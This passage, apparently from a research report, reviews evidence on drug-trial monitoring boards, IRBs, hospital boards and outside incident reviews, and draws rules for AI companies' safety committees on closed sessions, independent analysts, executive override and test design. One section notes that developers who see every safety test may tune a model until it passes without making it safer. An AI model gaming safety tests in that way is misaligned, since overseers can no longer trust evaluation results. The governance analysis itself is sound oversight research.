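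The researchers disagreed with the majority about the pooled rate. They would keep it within the board, because people who expect a certain death rate on placebo will use the pooled figure to guess how the drug is doing. That seems too strict, since the sponsor can often calculate the pooled rate from its own database. The survey had too few replies to establish what trial professionals in general believe, but it does show that even specialists disagree about which numbers are safe to share.

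### How far boards follow the rules

The clearest account of pressure in a closed session comes from the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of US trials that included hormone therapy. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded the trials. According to Ellenberg, who draws on an article by members of the monitoring board, the institute's staff saw the interim results and took full part in the monitoring sessions. They refused to let the board discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it on what to recommend.

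This was apparently the institute's usual practice. According to a 2009 paper on its procedures, when the institute was unhappy with a board's recommendations, it worked with the board to revise them until it could accept them. Ellenberg points out that outside experts who depend on the NIH for research grants may be reluctant to resist its staff. The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff. Another NIH institute, which funds research on infectious diseases, excluded staff with any scientific involvement in a trial from monitoring it.

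The HHS Office of Inspector General found in its 2013 review of NIH trials that staff from nine of the ten institutes involved had attended closed sessions where boards reviewed interim data. Some of the institutes' policies set no clear limit on staff attendance. One allowed in any "IC program staff", meaning employees of the institute that ran the programme.

People close to the trials disagreed about whether the presence of NIH staff mattered. Half of the 30 principal investigators who replied thought that institute staff should stay out of closed sessions, and six of 11 outside experts were concerned about how much staff took part. But only 14 of 180 board members said their board had not kept its independence from the NIH. Some saw practical benefits, because staff took the minutes and knew the investigators. The NIH agreed to make its policies clearer, but denied that the presence of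 its staff was a conflict of interest.

Like IRB members' opinions of their colleagues' conflicts, these answers are reassuring only if people notice pressure and are willing to report it. Letting one administrator take notes is very different from letting the officials responsible for a trial join the discussion, and a policy could easily allow the first and forbid the second.

The review also found boards that saw too little. In 14 of the 39 trials with meeting records, the board saw only masked data at every meeting. It is unclear whether any of these boards had asked for more. Only four of the ten institutes mentioned access to unmasked data in their policies, and 17 of the 180 members believed they had no such access. A board that can't compare the groups may know that 20 patients have died without knowing whether 18 of them were taking the drug. For boards that preferred to stay masked,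 one institute's sensible compromise was to consider letting a single member see the treatment groups.

A survey by Patti Tereskerz and colleagues, published in *Accountability in Research* in 2011, found similar gaps between what people thought DSMBs should do and what their own boards did. According to the newsletter article *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations*, all but one of 267 respondents wanted boards to have conflict-of-interest rules, but only 55 percent of DSMB members said their most recent board had any. Some of the other boards may have had rules that members had forgotten or never read, but rules that members don't know about can't do much good.

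Training was even rarer, with only 15 percent of members having received training or served an apprenticeship before joining their most recent board. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports more recent interviews with 22 members from several continents. Only one had received training specific to DSMBs, which suggests that little has changed. An untrained member may not realise that a casual remark to an investigator about the pooled figures can give away the result.

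Tereskerz's team also questioned 95 community members of IRBs, as a stand-in for the public. They generally wanted stricter rules than the investigators and statisticians did, but cared less about keeping the sponsor and the statistician masked. Nearly 30 percent of them had never heard of a DSMB, so they may not have understood what masking prevents. The finding suggests that a committee's rules on information may do little for public trust unless somebody explains them.

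### What industry trial protocols allow

Government funders are at least open about sitting in on meetings. For industry trials, the best evidence comes from protocols that researchers in Denmark obtained from ethics committees. A 2006 study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, cited by Paludan-Müller and colleagues, found that the sponsor had access to accumulating data in 16 of 44 industry trials. In another 16, the sponsor could stop the trial at any time, for any reason.

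Paludan-Müller's team, which included Gøtzsche, repeated the exercise with 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could review data during the trial in eight of them and could not in 14. It was unclear whether the sponsor could in the other 20. In 23 of the 42, the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason.

A protocol shows only what a sponsor is allowed to do. Some of these companies may never have looked at the data, and some may have seen only pooled figures. The newer trials are also more than a decade old. But the 20 unclear protocols are still a problem, because an ethics committee approved each of them, apparently without a written statement of whether the company could see the results as they accumulated.

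### The AstraZeneca vaccine dispute

A dispute in March 2021 shows what a board can do when it can report to someone besides the sponsor. AstraZeneca had tested its Covid-19 vaccine in a large trial, mostly in the United States and with US government support. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine was 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic disease.

The trial's DSMB had seen more recent results. It told the company and two government bodies supporting the trial that it was concerned about the announcement. One of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the board's concern public within hours. It said that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, which could have given an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked. The company replied that its figure came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. On 25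 March it published a fuller analysis that put effectiveness at 76 percent.

A DSMB usually advises the sponsor in confidence. If this board had been able to write only to AstraZeneca, the company could have concealed both the objection and the existence of newer data. The government institute could publish the concern without the company's agreement because it had access to the board and was not selling a vaccine.

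The benefit of this is less clear. The figure fell by only three percentage points, and AstraZeneca might have published the fuller analysis soon anyway. The public argument may also have reduced confidence in a vaccine that clearly worked. An outside channel is therefore most useful if the people who receive a concern can judge how serious it is before they announce it. Here they had very little time to do that, because the company had already published its own figure.

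### Whether the sponsor's own statistician should prepare the reports

Boards depend heavily on whoever turns the raw data into tables. Traditionally this was the trial's main statistician, who had helped design it and often worked for the sponsor or the investigators. Most industry trials now use a separate, independent statistician, as the FDA has recommended since 2006, though some statisticians still object to this practice.

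The case for separation starts from Ellenberg's heart-failure example. The main statistician normally helps decide whether to change a trial's design. A statistician who has also seen the interim results might discourage a change that would make the drug look worse, perhaps without meaning to. If the sponsor employs the statistician, it wants the drug to succeed, and the statistician works every day with colleagues who want to know how the drug is doing.

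The main objection to an independent statistician is that someone who had no part in designing the trial may understand it less well, miss an error in the data or struggle to answer the board's questions. Independent statisticians also cost money, and experienced ones are scarce. The review *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites several authors who, for these reasons, would let the sponsor's or the trial's own statistician do the analysis, as long as that person plays no role in changing the design.

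Ellenberg describes a version of this compromise. The main statistician prepares the board's reports as before. If someone proposes a major change to the trial, a second statistician who hasn't seen the results takes over that decision. Since such changes are rare, most trials would never need the second statistician.

This solves the problem of design changes, but it leaves a person with ties to the sponsor or the investigators deciding how to present the results to the board. A worrying pattern can disappear if the analyst groups side effects into categories that are too broad or too narrow, and the board may never think to ask for a different table. A better answer to the objection about knowledge is to give the independent statisticians all the data from the start of the trial and expect them to know the protocol thoroughly, as Calis and colleagues propose. That costs more, but it keeps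 them both well informed and independent. Ellenberg thought in 2012 that the argument was moving towards separation. Neither side seems to have compared the quality of the reports that the two arrangements produce.

### Where the official guidance stands

FDA's 2024 draft was still not final at the end of July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). Advarra sells services to DSMBs, so it has an interest in persuading sponsors to update their charters, but it has no obvious reason to misstate the draft's status.

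Even the final version will consist of recommendations. FDA regulations require a DSMB only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. For other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The draft also discusses boards that oversee all of a company's trials for a product. Such a board would resemble an AI company's standing safety committee more than the usual DSMB does.

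ICH, a council that harmonises drug regulation across countries, adopted the final version of its international standard for running trials, the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), on 16 June 2026. The EU's edition, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), followed on 14 July. The latest addition is an annex on trials that take place partly outside clinics or in ordinary medical practice, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. The guideline defines an independent data monitoring committee as one that the sponsor "may" establish, as ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) shows. So the international standard, like the US one, generally leaves it to the sponsor to set up the body that will check its trial.

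The NIH is revising its 1998 rules on data and safety monitoring. It published a draft on 2 November 2026 and will take comments until 6 January 2027, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. The draft would require a monitoring plan for all clinical research the NIH funds, not just trials, with closer oversight of riskier studies.

### Whether independent boards stop trials differently

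None of these reviews and surveys connects a board's independence to its decisions about stopping trials. FDA's draft and Ellenberg's article both argue for independence, but neither cites a study comparing the stopping decisions of more and less independent boards. The trial literature is large and may contain such a study, but the people best placed to use one have relied on reasoning and particular cases.

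In the 39 trials for which the Inspector General's review had meeting records, boards recommended stopping seven, four because the treatment wasn't working and three because too few patients had joined. All seven trials ended. No board recommended stopping because of harm, which might mean that the treatments were safe, or that boards with the funder in the room were slow to raise the alarm. The review doesn't show which, because the funder's staff attended closed sessions at almost every institute, leaving hardly anything to compare them with.

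An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give many small panels of experienced committee members the same interim report from a finished trial, and have a sponsor's representative attend a randomly chosen half of the meetings. If the panels with a representative were less likely to recommend stopping the trial, that would be good evidence that the representative influenced them, although members might behave differently when no real patients were at risk.

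### Which of these rules suit an AI company

An AI company can't copy the whole procedure, because its reasons for secrecy are different. Interim results can spoil a trial if the sponsor learns them. A company's own staff usually run the safety tests on its models, and the developers need to know about failures so they can fix them. But if developers see every test, they may adjust the model until it passes without making it safer. The committee could hold back some tests and have someone outside the development team run them just before it decides.

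The rule on closed sessions applies much more directly. The team that built a model should explain it, answer questions, and then leave while the committee discusses it. Any executive who wants the release to go ahead should leave too. This takes almost no effort, and the Women's Health Initiative shows what can happen without it.

The committee also needs an equivalent of the data cut. Developers may keep changing a model while others are testing it, so the report should specify the exact version tested, and the model should be tested again after any later change that could affect safety. Otherwise the committee could approve a release based on outdated results.

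An analyst who answers to the committee should prepare the report. The analyst should have access to the raw results and be allowed to run further tests without telling the developers. A summary written by the development team might be accurate and still leave out the test the committee most needed to see.

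## Setting the role of executives and the power to overrule

An executive can take part in safety oversight by sitting on the committee, acting on its findings, or overruling it. A company can allow some of these roles and forbid others. For example, a chief executive might stay out of the committee's discussions but still be responsible for fixing the problems it reports.

Hospital researchers tend to find better care where leaders involve themselves in safety, while the rules for IRBs and DSMBs are meant to keep people who want a project to go ahead away from the decision. The two conflict less than they seem to, because most of the hospital studies are about boards that supervise executives. Those studies offer little evidence on whether an executive should sit on a safety committee. In the best experiment on executives themselves, their visits to hospital wards slightly lowered nurses'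 opinion of whether safety was improving.

### Boards that pay attention to quality

In Jiang and colleagues' survey, hospitals with a board quality committee had lower mortality than hospitals without one. They also scored higher on process of care, which measures how often patients receive the recommended treatment. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* reports scores of 83.8 percent with a committee and 80.2 percent without.

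Jiang and colleagues' *Board oversight of quality* also reports that hospitals did better still when physician leaders took part in the committee. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal body where two of the researchers worked, specifies in *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality* that this meant a chief medical officer or a vice president of medical affairs. Both are executives, so this is the closest any of the board studies comes to testing whether an executive should sit on an oversight committee, and the result favours including one.

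This evidence is still weak. A chief medical officer is also a doctor, so the committee may have benefited from the officer's medical knowledge rather than their rank. Hospitals that put a chief medical officer on the committee may already have been better run. The information about the boards came from hospital presidents and chief executives, who may have made the boards sound better than they were.

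Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed 722 board chairs. Only 44 percent put quality among their top two criteria for judging the chief executive, as O'Reilly (2009) reported when the results first appeared. Hospitals that performed well on 19 measures of care were more likely than poor performers to have a quality committee and a board that spent at least a fifth of its time on clinical quality. Attentive boards may improve care, or the boards of struggling hospitals may have to spend their meetings on finances.

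Jha et al. later surveyed 171 English chairs, of whom 132 replied, and concluded that chairs in both countries tended to greatly overestimate the quality of their hospitals' care. This may be partly because chairs get much of their information from managers.

Quality of care was on the agenda of every board meeting at 98 percent of English hospitals and 68 percent of US ones, according to FierceHealthcare's *Study: Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care*. Yet the link between a board's attention to quality and the hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. Perhaps attention helps less when every board is expected to show it. But a real effect would also be hard to detect when nearly all boards discuss quality, because researchers have few inattentive boards to compare them with.

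*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) surveyed hospitals in both countries and scored their boards and front-line managers separately. Better-managed hospitals gave better care, and hospitals whose boards scored above the median had better management, with an average score of 2.98 compared with 2.70 elsewhere. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher, a modest link.

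Surveys like these can't prove that boards have an effect, although Relias Media called the effect "proven and quantified". The study is even less informative about executives. Boivin (2015) points out in *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes* that the researchers didn't look at how boards and top executives work together.

The same weakness is common in research on hospital boards. Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers and found clear differences between the boards of high- and low-performing hospitals. However, much of the research used cross-sectional surveys, which measure each hospital only once and so can't show whether the good board or the good results came first. The reviewers called the field "relatively inchoate".

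*The role of hospital managers* covers 19 studies, only five of which used objective measures such as mortality. Six papers suggested that managers' involvement helped, and six suggested that it made little difference or did harm. Three papers are in both groups because their results were mixed. One of the harms was lower staff productivity, which isn't a safety outcome.

Even if attentive boards do improve care, that is mainly a reason to supervise executives. One of the practices associated with lower mortality in Jiang's survey was tying executives' evaluations to quality, which helps a board hold them to account. Most US hospital board chairs are volunteers, often with full-time jobs elsewhere, so they are closer to outside overseers than to managers.

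### A randomised test of managers' visits

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested executive involvement directly. They recruited a random sample of 92 US hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month programme that began in January 2005. The other 68 served as controls.

The programme ran in cycles of about three months, each devoted to one hospital unit, such as an emergency department, an intensive care unit or a surgical ward. Senior managers, including the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, visited the unit for 30 minutes to two hours, each watching a different person or process. They could also hold an open meeting where staff raised safety concerns. The managers then met some of the staff and the hospital's patient safety officer to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible for them.

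Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. Tucker and Singer compared 56 units that took part with 138 similar units in the control hospitals. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size, they found that the change in nurses' ratings was 0.17 points less favourable in the units with the programme. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation of the changes among those units.

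The managers mostly carried out the programme. The average unit had more than three visits, identified 19 problems and acted on 11 of them, so inaction doesn't explain the disappointing result.

The experiment doesn't establish that the visits made patients less safe. The hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, so Tucker and Singer had to rely on nurses' opinions. Nurses may have noticed more hazards because they were asked about them, even if care stayed the same. Clinical results that became public later showed no significant pattern. The experiment also lost four of the 24 programme hospitals and 20 of the 68 controls, and only 39 percent of the staff surveyed at the end replied.

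Other research on executives' visits is more favourable, but most of it is more open to other explanations. *High performing hospitals* describes a survey of 706 hospital units. Safety climate, meaning how seriously staff think their workplace takes safety, was better in units where at least 60 percent of the staff had experienced an executive's visit, but executives may prefer to visit units where things are going well. Tucker and Singer mention a group of seven hospitals that started a visiting programme. Only two kept it up for three years, and they reported better staff perceptions. The results at the five that stopped were never published.

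*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* reports an earlier randomised trial in a single hospital, in which six executives were to visit their units three times, about every four weeks. According to Tucker and Singer, perceptions improved only among the staff who took part in a visit. That comparison isn't randomised, and the nurses who took part may have been the keenest. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* cites a review of eight studies of such visits. All eight reported improvements in staff perceptions or safety culture, but none reported lower risks or better results for patients.

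### What separated the units that improved

Results varied widely between units. In the five that improved most, nurses' ratings rose by an average of 0.85 points, and in the five that declined most they fell by 1.4. Tucker and Singer looked for what these units had done differently. The study assigned hospitals to the programme at random but did not randomise how each unit carried it out, so this comparison is observational.

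Units did better when senior managers took responsibility for getting particular problems solved. Tucker and Singer's analysis implies that a unit's ratings would have improved by 0.79 points more if senior managers had been responsible for all of its problems rather than none. They attribute the whole gain to a 23-percentage-point increase in the share of problems assigned this way, but that appears to be a slip, because an increase of that size would go with a gain of about 0.18 points.

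Units also did better when more of the problems they solved were easy. This finding comes from 24 units in eight hospitals, the only ones that had ranked their problems. Solving the most serious problems made no measurable difference, but about 21 of the 24 units had solved their top-ranked problem, leaving few units for comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence that a hospital can leave its worst hazards alone.

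Tucker and Singer think the successful units were those where managers acted on what they heard. In one, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people to prepare medicines at the same time, and the managers agreed to move it. At another hospital, the emergency department's manager spent an entire staff meeting ranking problems and left no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none of the problems.

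This explanation is plausible, but the share of problems that a unit addressed was almost unrelated to the change in its ratings (a correlation of 0.08). If action was what mattered, units that addressed more of their problems should have improved more. The correlation may be low partly because units counted weak solutions as action. In one of the units that declined most, nine of the solutions were to "educate staff".

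Two of the units that did badly had to wait for another group, such as the hospital's patient-safety committee, to confirm a problem before anybody could work on it. One chief executive defended the arrangement by saying "you can't fix them all". The safety officer at the same hospital said that staff who had become more aware of problems grew resentful when they saw no solutions. Ratings in that hospital's emergency department fell from 4.3 to 2.0. The study averaged at most about six nurses per unit, so a few unhappy people could have caused much of the drop.

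This is a reason for an AI company not to send every safety problem through the committee. An engineer who finds a simple flaw in a model's safeguards should be able to fix it at once and tell the committee afterwards. The committee's approval is worth waiting for when deciding whether to release the model.

### Why managers see fewer problems than their staff

Managers tend to think their hospitals are safer than front-line staff do. Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, analysed 18,361 replies from staff at 92 hospitals. They measured how often answers suggested a poor safety climate, such as staff saying they feared punishment for mistakes. Front-line workers gave such answers 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a gap of 4.8 percentage points.

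Later studies elsewhere also suggest that managers view safety more favorably than clinical staff do. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, 7.45 percent of managers' answers indicated a problem, the lowest share of any group, compared with 10.19 percent of physicians' answers. In *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, managers rated hospital management's promotion of safety at 3.91 points and practical nurses rated it at 3.21, though only 23 managers took part.

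In the American survey, described in AHRQ's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, about 30 percent of all respondents had encountered unsafe care, and managers were roughly as likely to say so as front-line staff. The gap was much wider for fear of blame or punishment, which 34 percent of front-line staff reported but only 19 percent of senior managers. Some of that difference probably reflects real risk, because senior managers have less to fear. These results suggest that complacency, or an interest in believing that all is well, does not fully explain why managers and front-line staff see safety differently.

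Among nurses, 19.1 percent of answers from the front line were worrying, compared with 11.5 percent from senior management. Among doctors, the shares were much closer, at 17.0 and 16.1 percent. The researchers suggest that most doctors who become managers continue to treat patients, whereas other managers usually stop. If managers' stake in the hospital's reputation explained the gap among nurses, we would expect a similar gap among doctors. The main cause may therefore be distance from patient care, although doctors could also differ from nurses in how safe they feel speaking up.

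AHRQ also notes that the hospitals with the widest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. This pattern is less informative than it seems, because front-line staff greatly outnumber senior managers, so their complaints both worsen a hospital's overall score and widen the gap.

*Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compares staff opinions of the safety climate at 91 US hospitals with Patient Safety Indicators, which pick out possible safety failures. Hospitals where front-line staff had a better opinion of the safety climate had fewer of these possible failures, but senior managers' opinions did not predict them. This is a good reason to ask front-line staff, though managers' opinions may still be informative. A hospital has few senior managers, so their average opinion is a noisier measure and would predict less even if each manager were equally well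 informed.

A committee that hears about safety only from executives is likely to think things are safer than they are, even if the executives are honest. At an AI company, the people who run the safety tests should be able to report to the committee directly and without their managers knowing who said what.

### Who can overrule whom

Under section 46.112 of the federal rules, in the eCFR, officials at a research institution can block a study but can't approve one without the IRB. The FDA's rule for the studies it regulates, eCFR's *Review by institution*, has the same wording. Other committees have much less protection from being overruled.

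| Committee | Can executives go ahead against its advice or decision? | Can they stop work it has approved or supported? |
|---|---|---|
| IRB | No | Yes |
| DSMB | Usually, because the board only advises the sponsor | Usually |
| Patient-safety committee | Usually, because it answers to management | Yes |
| Board quality committee | Not if the governing board backs the committee | Yes, unless the governing board objects |

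The one-sided rule means that a study needs approval from both the committee and the executive, and how much the executive's approval adds depends on how independent the committee is. Suppose each would wrongly approve one dangerous study in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one dangerous study in 25. If the committee follows the executive's lead, the figure stays at one in five.

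Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe projects. If the committee and the executive each wrongly refuse one safe project in ten, and their mistakes are again unrelated, together they will refuse 19 in every 100 safe projects. Whether the second approval is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous project than to refuse a safe one.

Federal rules also make it harder to quietly reverse an IRB's decision. If a board suspends a study, it must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department concerned. Federal officials can also inspect the board's minutes, which must record the reasons for any refusal and summarize disputed issues. An executive could still press the board to change its mind, or replace its members when their terms end. But the records would show that the board had changed its position,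 which would at least invite questions.

A DSMB has to rely more on persuasion. The VIGOR board could press Merck for an early analysis of heart problems, but it could not run the company's analysis itself, and it accepted a compromise. This is a documented case of a sponsor resisting a board's request, though not of a sponsor ignoring advice to stop a trial.

Sponsors often follow their boards' advice. All the NIH trials that boards recommended stopping ended, but none of those recommendations was about harm, and the funder had little reason to keep paying for failing trials. Advisory power is harder to rely on when the sponsor has a promising product and the board thinks it may be dangerous.

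### Do executives fix problems but distort judgements?

One way to reconcile the hospital studies with the rules for IRBs and DSMBs is to suppose that executives are good at fixing problems but make it harder for others to judge them well. Fixing a problem often takes money or the cooperation of several departments, and executives control both. Judging whether a project is safe requires neither, and an executive who wants the project to go ahead may sway the people judging it.

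Reasonable evidence supports the idea that executives help fix problems. In Tucker and Singer's study, units improved more when a senior manager was responsible for particular problems. In another survey, summarised in *The role of hospital managers*, 97 percent of respondents said senior managers' support had helped them introduce a programme for elderly patients, but the respondents were managers themselves. Interviews at 14 hospitals about preventing infections suggested that a committed chief executive was helpful but not always necessary, as long as other leaders were committed.

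The evidence that executives distort judgements is weaker. Managers' rosier view of safety shows that they may judge badly themselves, but not that they change a committee's decisions. The best support is testimony from the Women's Health Initiative, where the funder's staff pressed the monitoring board on what to recommend. However, hospitals with a chief medical officer on the board quality committee did better, which is evidence against the claim. No study seems to have compared a committee's decisions with and without an executive present.

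A better explanation may be that the executive's stake in the decision matters more than the type of task. A hospital executive loses very little by admitting that a medication room is too small, but a drug company can lose a product if a safety board recommends stopping its trial. Hospital studies have mostly looked at situations where executives had no strong reason to resist bad news, while the IRB and DSMB rules are for situations where someone has such a reason. If this is right, hospital executives should be unreliable judges when a finding threatens them personally, as when an investigation might blame them for a patient's death.

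Executives can also influence a decision without attending the meeting. In the infection interviews, successful leaders did their politicking before an issue came to a committee vote. They were trying to make patients safer, so this probably helped, but an executive who wanted to rush out an unsafe product could use the same method. Keeping executives out of the closed session is worth doing, but it won't protect a committee whose members depend on them for promotion.

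### The powers an AI company should give its executives

The decision to release an AI model resembles the drug trial more than the medication room. Executives may have promised the model to customers or investors, and they often own shares in the company. People with a stake in the release shouldn't vote on it, even if they know the model well.

It is harder to decide whether an executive with no direct stake in the release should sit on the committee. The findings on chief medical officers in Jiang's survey suggest that someone senior who still does technical work could be useful there. At an AI company, that might be a head of security who still investigates attacks. But a company with only one or two important products may struggle to find a senior person whose pay and standing don't depend on them.

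Executives should have a much larger role once the committee has found a problem. If the problem needs money or several teams to fix, one named executive should be responsible for fixing it by a deadline and reporting back to the committee. Tucker and Singer's results suggest that this is more likely to work than asking executives to show a general interest in safety. The executive shouldn't also decide whether the fix is good enough, because that is another judgement about the release.

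The IRB rule is the best precedent for the power to overrule. A chief executive should be free to delay a model that the committee has approved, but not to release one that the committee has put on hold. There is no good evidence that binding committees prevent more harm than advisory ones, so the case for this rule rests on the reasoning that an advisory committee has the least influence when the company most wants to ignore its advice.

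A committee with binding authority can also make serious mistakes, so the company needs a way to correct them. The committee could lift its own hold when it sees new evidence, and the board of directors could hear an appeal. If the directors overrule the committee, they should record their reasons and the committee's objections in writing. An appeal to the directors is only a partial safeguard because they also want the company to make money, but they are further from the project than the executives who promised to deliver it.

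## Investigating harm: internal teams and outside reviewers

Oversight committees also have to find out why something went wrong. After a serious incident, a hospital usually investigates itself, so the investigators work for the same employer as the people who may have caused the harm. The obvious remedy is to bring in someone from outside.

In UK maternity care, outsiders have reviewed cases that hospitals had already reviewed themselves. The outsiders found more lessons, but they also used a better method, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from their independence. The recent inquiry into baby deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital suggests that outside reviewers may be of little use if executives decide what to ask them, what to tell them and what to do with their answers.

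### How a hospital investigates itself

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. Someone files an incident report, and a manager decides how serious it was. If it was serious enough, the hospital appoints a small team of its own staff to read the patient's notes, interview the people involved and put together a timeline.

Many hospitals then use root cause analysis, which means tracing an event to its underlying causes. The team might find that the nurse misread the display on a drug pump, that the ward had two kinds of pump with different displays, and that the hospital had bought the second kind because it was cheaper. The team recommends changes, and a senior manager or a committee approves the report and an action plan.

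The hospital's interests can affect each of these steps. A manager who classes the error as minor may avoid an investigation. The team may stop at the nurse's mistake and never reach the purchasing decision, because retraining a nurse costs much less than replacing the pumps. The person who signs off the report may be the one who bought them. None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, since the nurse's mistake is also the easiest cause to establish.

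Sometimes there is little sign that a hospital investigated a death. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* examined the case notes of 233 women in the UK and Ireland who died between 2012 and 2014. The notes of 60 percent included a review by the hospital, and those of another 16 percent mentioned one. The remaining 24 percent neither included nor mentioned a review, although some hospitals may have filed theirs elsewhere.

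Of the 140 reviews in the notes, 25 were done by a single person and only 17 involved anyone from outside. Only 84 are known to have involved an obstetrician or gynaecologist. Maternity staff tended to be missing from reviews when the woman had died in another hospital or department, such as intensive care. Hospitals evidently had trouble including the right internal staff, which is a different problem from bias, and adding an outsider might not solve it.

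### Reviewing the same cases twice

*Towards optimising local reviews of severe incidents in maternity care* compares hospitals' own reviews of the care given to women with severe pregnancy complications to outside reviews of the same cases. Using the same cases avoids the selection problem that affects most comparisons of oversight.

The outside reviewers identified many lessons that the hospitals had missed. In half the cases, they recommended managing the woman's care differently. They also found good care in every case, so they weren't just harsher critics. None recommended disciplining a member of staff, which was one of the most notable differences from the hospitals' reviews. That fits the suspicion that hospitals find it convenient to blame individuals. But only an employer can discipline its staff, so we would expect outsiders to recommend it less often anyway.

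The hospitals' reviews were often poor for reasons that had little to do with loyalty. Hospitals wrote a formal report on only a third of the cases, and very few used a recognised method such as root cause analysis. Only one review brought together midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists, and fewer than one in six involved the patient. The outside reviewers all followed the same national procedure and had taken the same online training. The researchers suggest that this could explain the differences.

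MBRRACE-UK's *Information for panel members* shows how structured these national enquiries can be. The programme monitors deaths of mothers and babies across the UK, and the instructions are for a 2021/22 enquiry into the care of babies. Up to 12 people from different specialties meet under a neutral chair from the programme's team. One member presents each case, the panel tries to resolve any disagreement about the standard of care, and it then completes a single evaluation form. A hospital could follow nearly all of this procedure with its own staff.

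The comparison is therefore good evidence that structured outside reviews find more lessons than unstructured internal ones. To learn what independence adds, researchers would have to have trained insiders follow the same procedure and see how much of the gap remained. They would also have to check whether the extra findings were accurate.

The midwife Donna Ockenden led a much larger re-examination at the Shrewsbury and Telford hospitals in England, where she and a team of outside clinicians reviewed the maternity care of more than a thousand families. In their final report, in 2022, they found that the hospitals had failed to investigate some serious incidents and had investigated others badly, so they missed chances to prevent later harm. This is strong evidence that one institution's internal investigations can fail for years. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because the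 review took place where people already suspected a problem, and many of the families came forward themselves.

### When every hospital uses the same method

Since 2018, the Perinatal Mortality Review Tool has given UK hospitals a standard way to review the deaths of babies before, during and shortly after birth, which removes some of the difference in method. Hospitals had started over 23,000 reviews by the time the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit published *Learning from Standardised Reviews When Babies Die* (2023), which covers 4,111 reviews completed in a single year. The report's first key message concerns bringing in a relevant professional from outside the hospital's organisation to provide "fresh eyes".

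Hospitals have partly adopted this. In the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit's *Learning from Standardised Reviews When Babies Die* (2024), about half of the reviews included an outside professional. That is far more than the 12 percent in the study of maternal deaths, though the two figures cover different kinds of death and different years.

Panels using the tool also grade the care that mother and baby received. Comparing the grades given by panels with and without an outsider would be fairer than comparing structured with unstructured reviews, but selection could still bias the result because hospitals choose when to invite an outsider. They might, for instance, invite outsiders mainly for the most worrying deaths.

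The programme could easily run a fairer test. It could pick a random sample of deaths, send an outsider to half of the reviews, and ask a second panel to grade the care in all the cases without knowing which reviews had an outsider. That would show whether an outsider makes a panel more critical and whether it makes the panel more accurate.

### How executives used outside reviews at the Countess of Chester

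Deaths of newborn babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, rose in 2015 and 2016. Senior doctors came to suspect that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was deliberately harming babies. In 2023 she was convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others, and the government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall.

Thirlwall's final report came out on 15 September 2026. She examined how the hospital and the bodies around it had responded to the doctors' concerns. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), she did not re-examine the convictions and was explicit about not interfering with the work of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

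By July 2016, the hospital had moved Letby to clerical work and asked an outside body, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, for a review. The executives' risk register for that month mentioned an "apparent increased mortality" and an independent review of the neonatal service. But the doctors' suspicion of deliberate harm was missing from that register, the urgent risk register and the minutes of the directors' group, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024). Anyone relying on these records would have thought the hospital had a problem with its service.

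The college recommended a detailed review of the babies' case notes. The medical director, Ian Harvey, asked Jane Hawdon, a specialist in newborn babies at a London hospital, to do it. She examined the cases of 13 babies who had died and four who had nearly died. Moritz (2024) reported for the BBC that Hawdon found that four deaths remained unexplained and recommended investigating them further. ITV's *Specialist doctor ‘felt misled’ about suspicion over baby deaths* (2024) reports that she told the inquiry she felt misled because nobody at the hospital had told her that doctors suspected a member of staff.

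In February 2017, the hospital published a redacted version of the college's report. That month, the chief executive, Tony Chambers, told the board that the independent case review "did not identify a single causal factor or raise concerns regarding unnatural causes", according to board minutes quoted by the health service magazine HSJ. He may have mentioned the four unexplained deaths elsewhere in the meeting. He seems to have been describing Hawdon's review. If so, his statement was much less reassuring than it sounded, because she had not known that anyone suspected unnatural causes. The executives first met the police on 5 May 2017, about ten months after Letby left the ward.

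Hawdon was well qualified and did not work at the hospital, so she would pass most tests of affiliation and expertise. But the executives still controlled what she knew. Her position was similar to that of a DSMB that sees only masked data, except that she did not know what was withheld from her, as such a board does.

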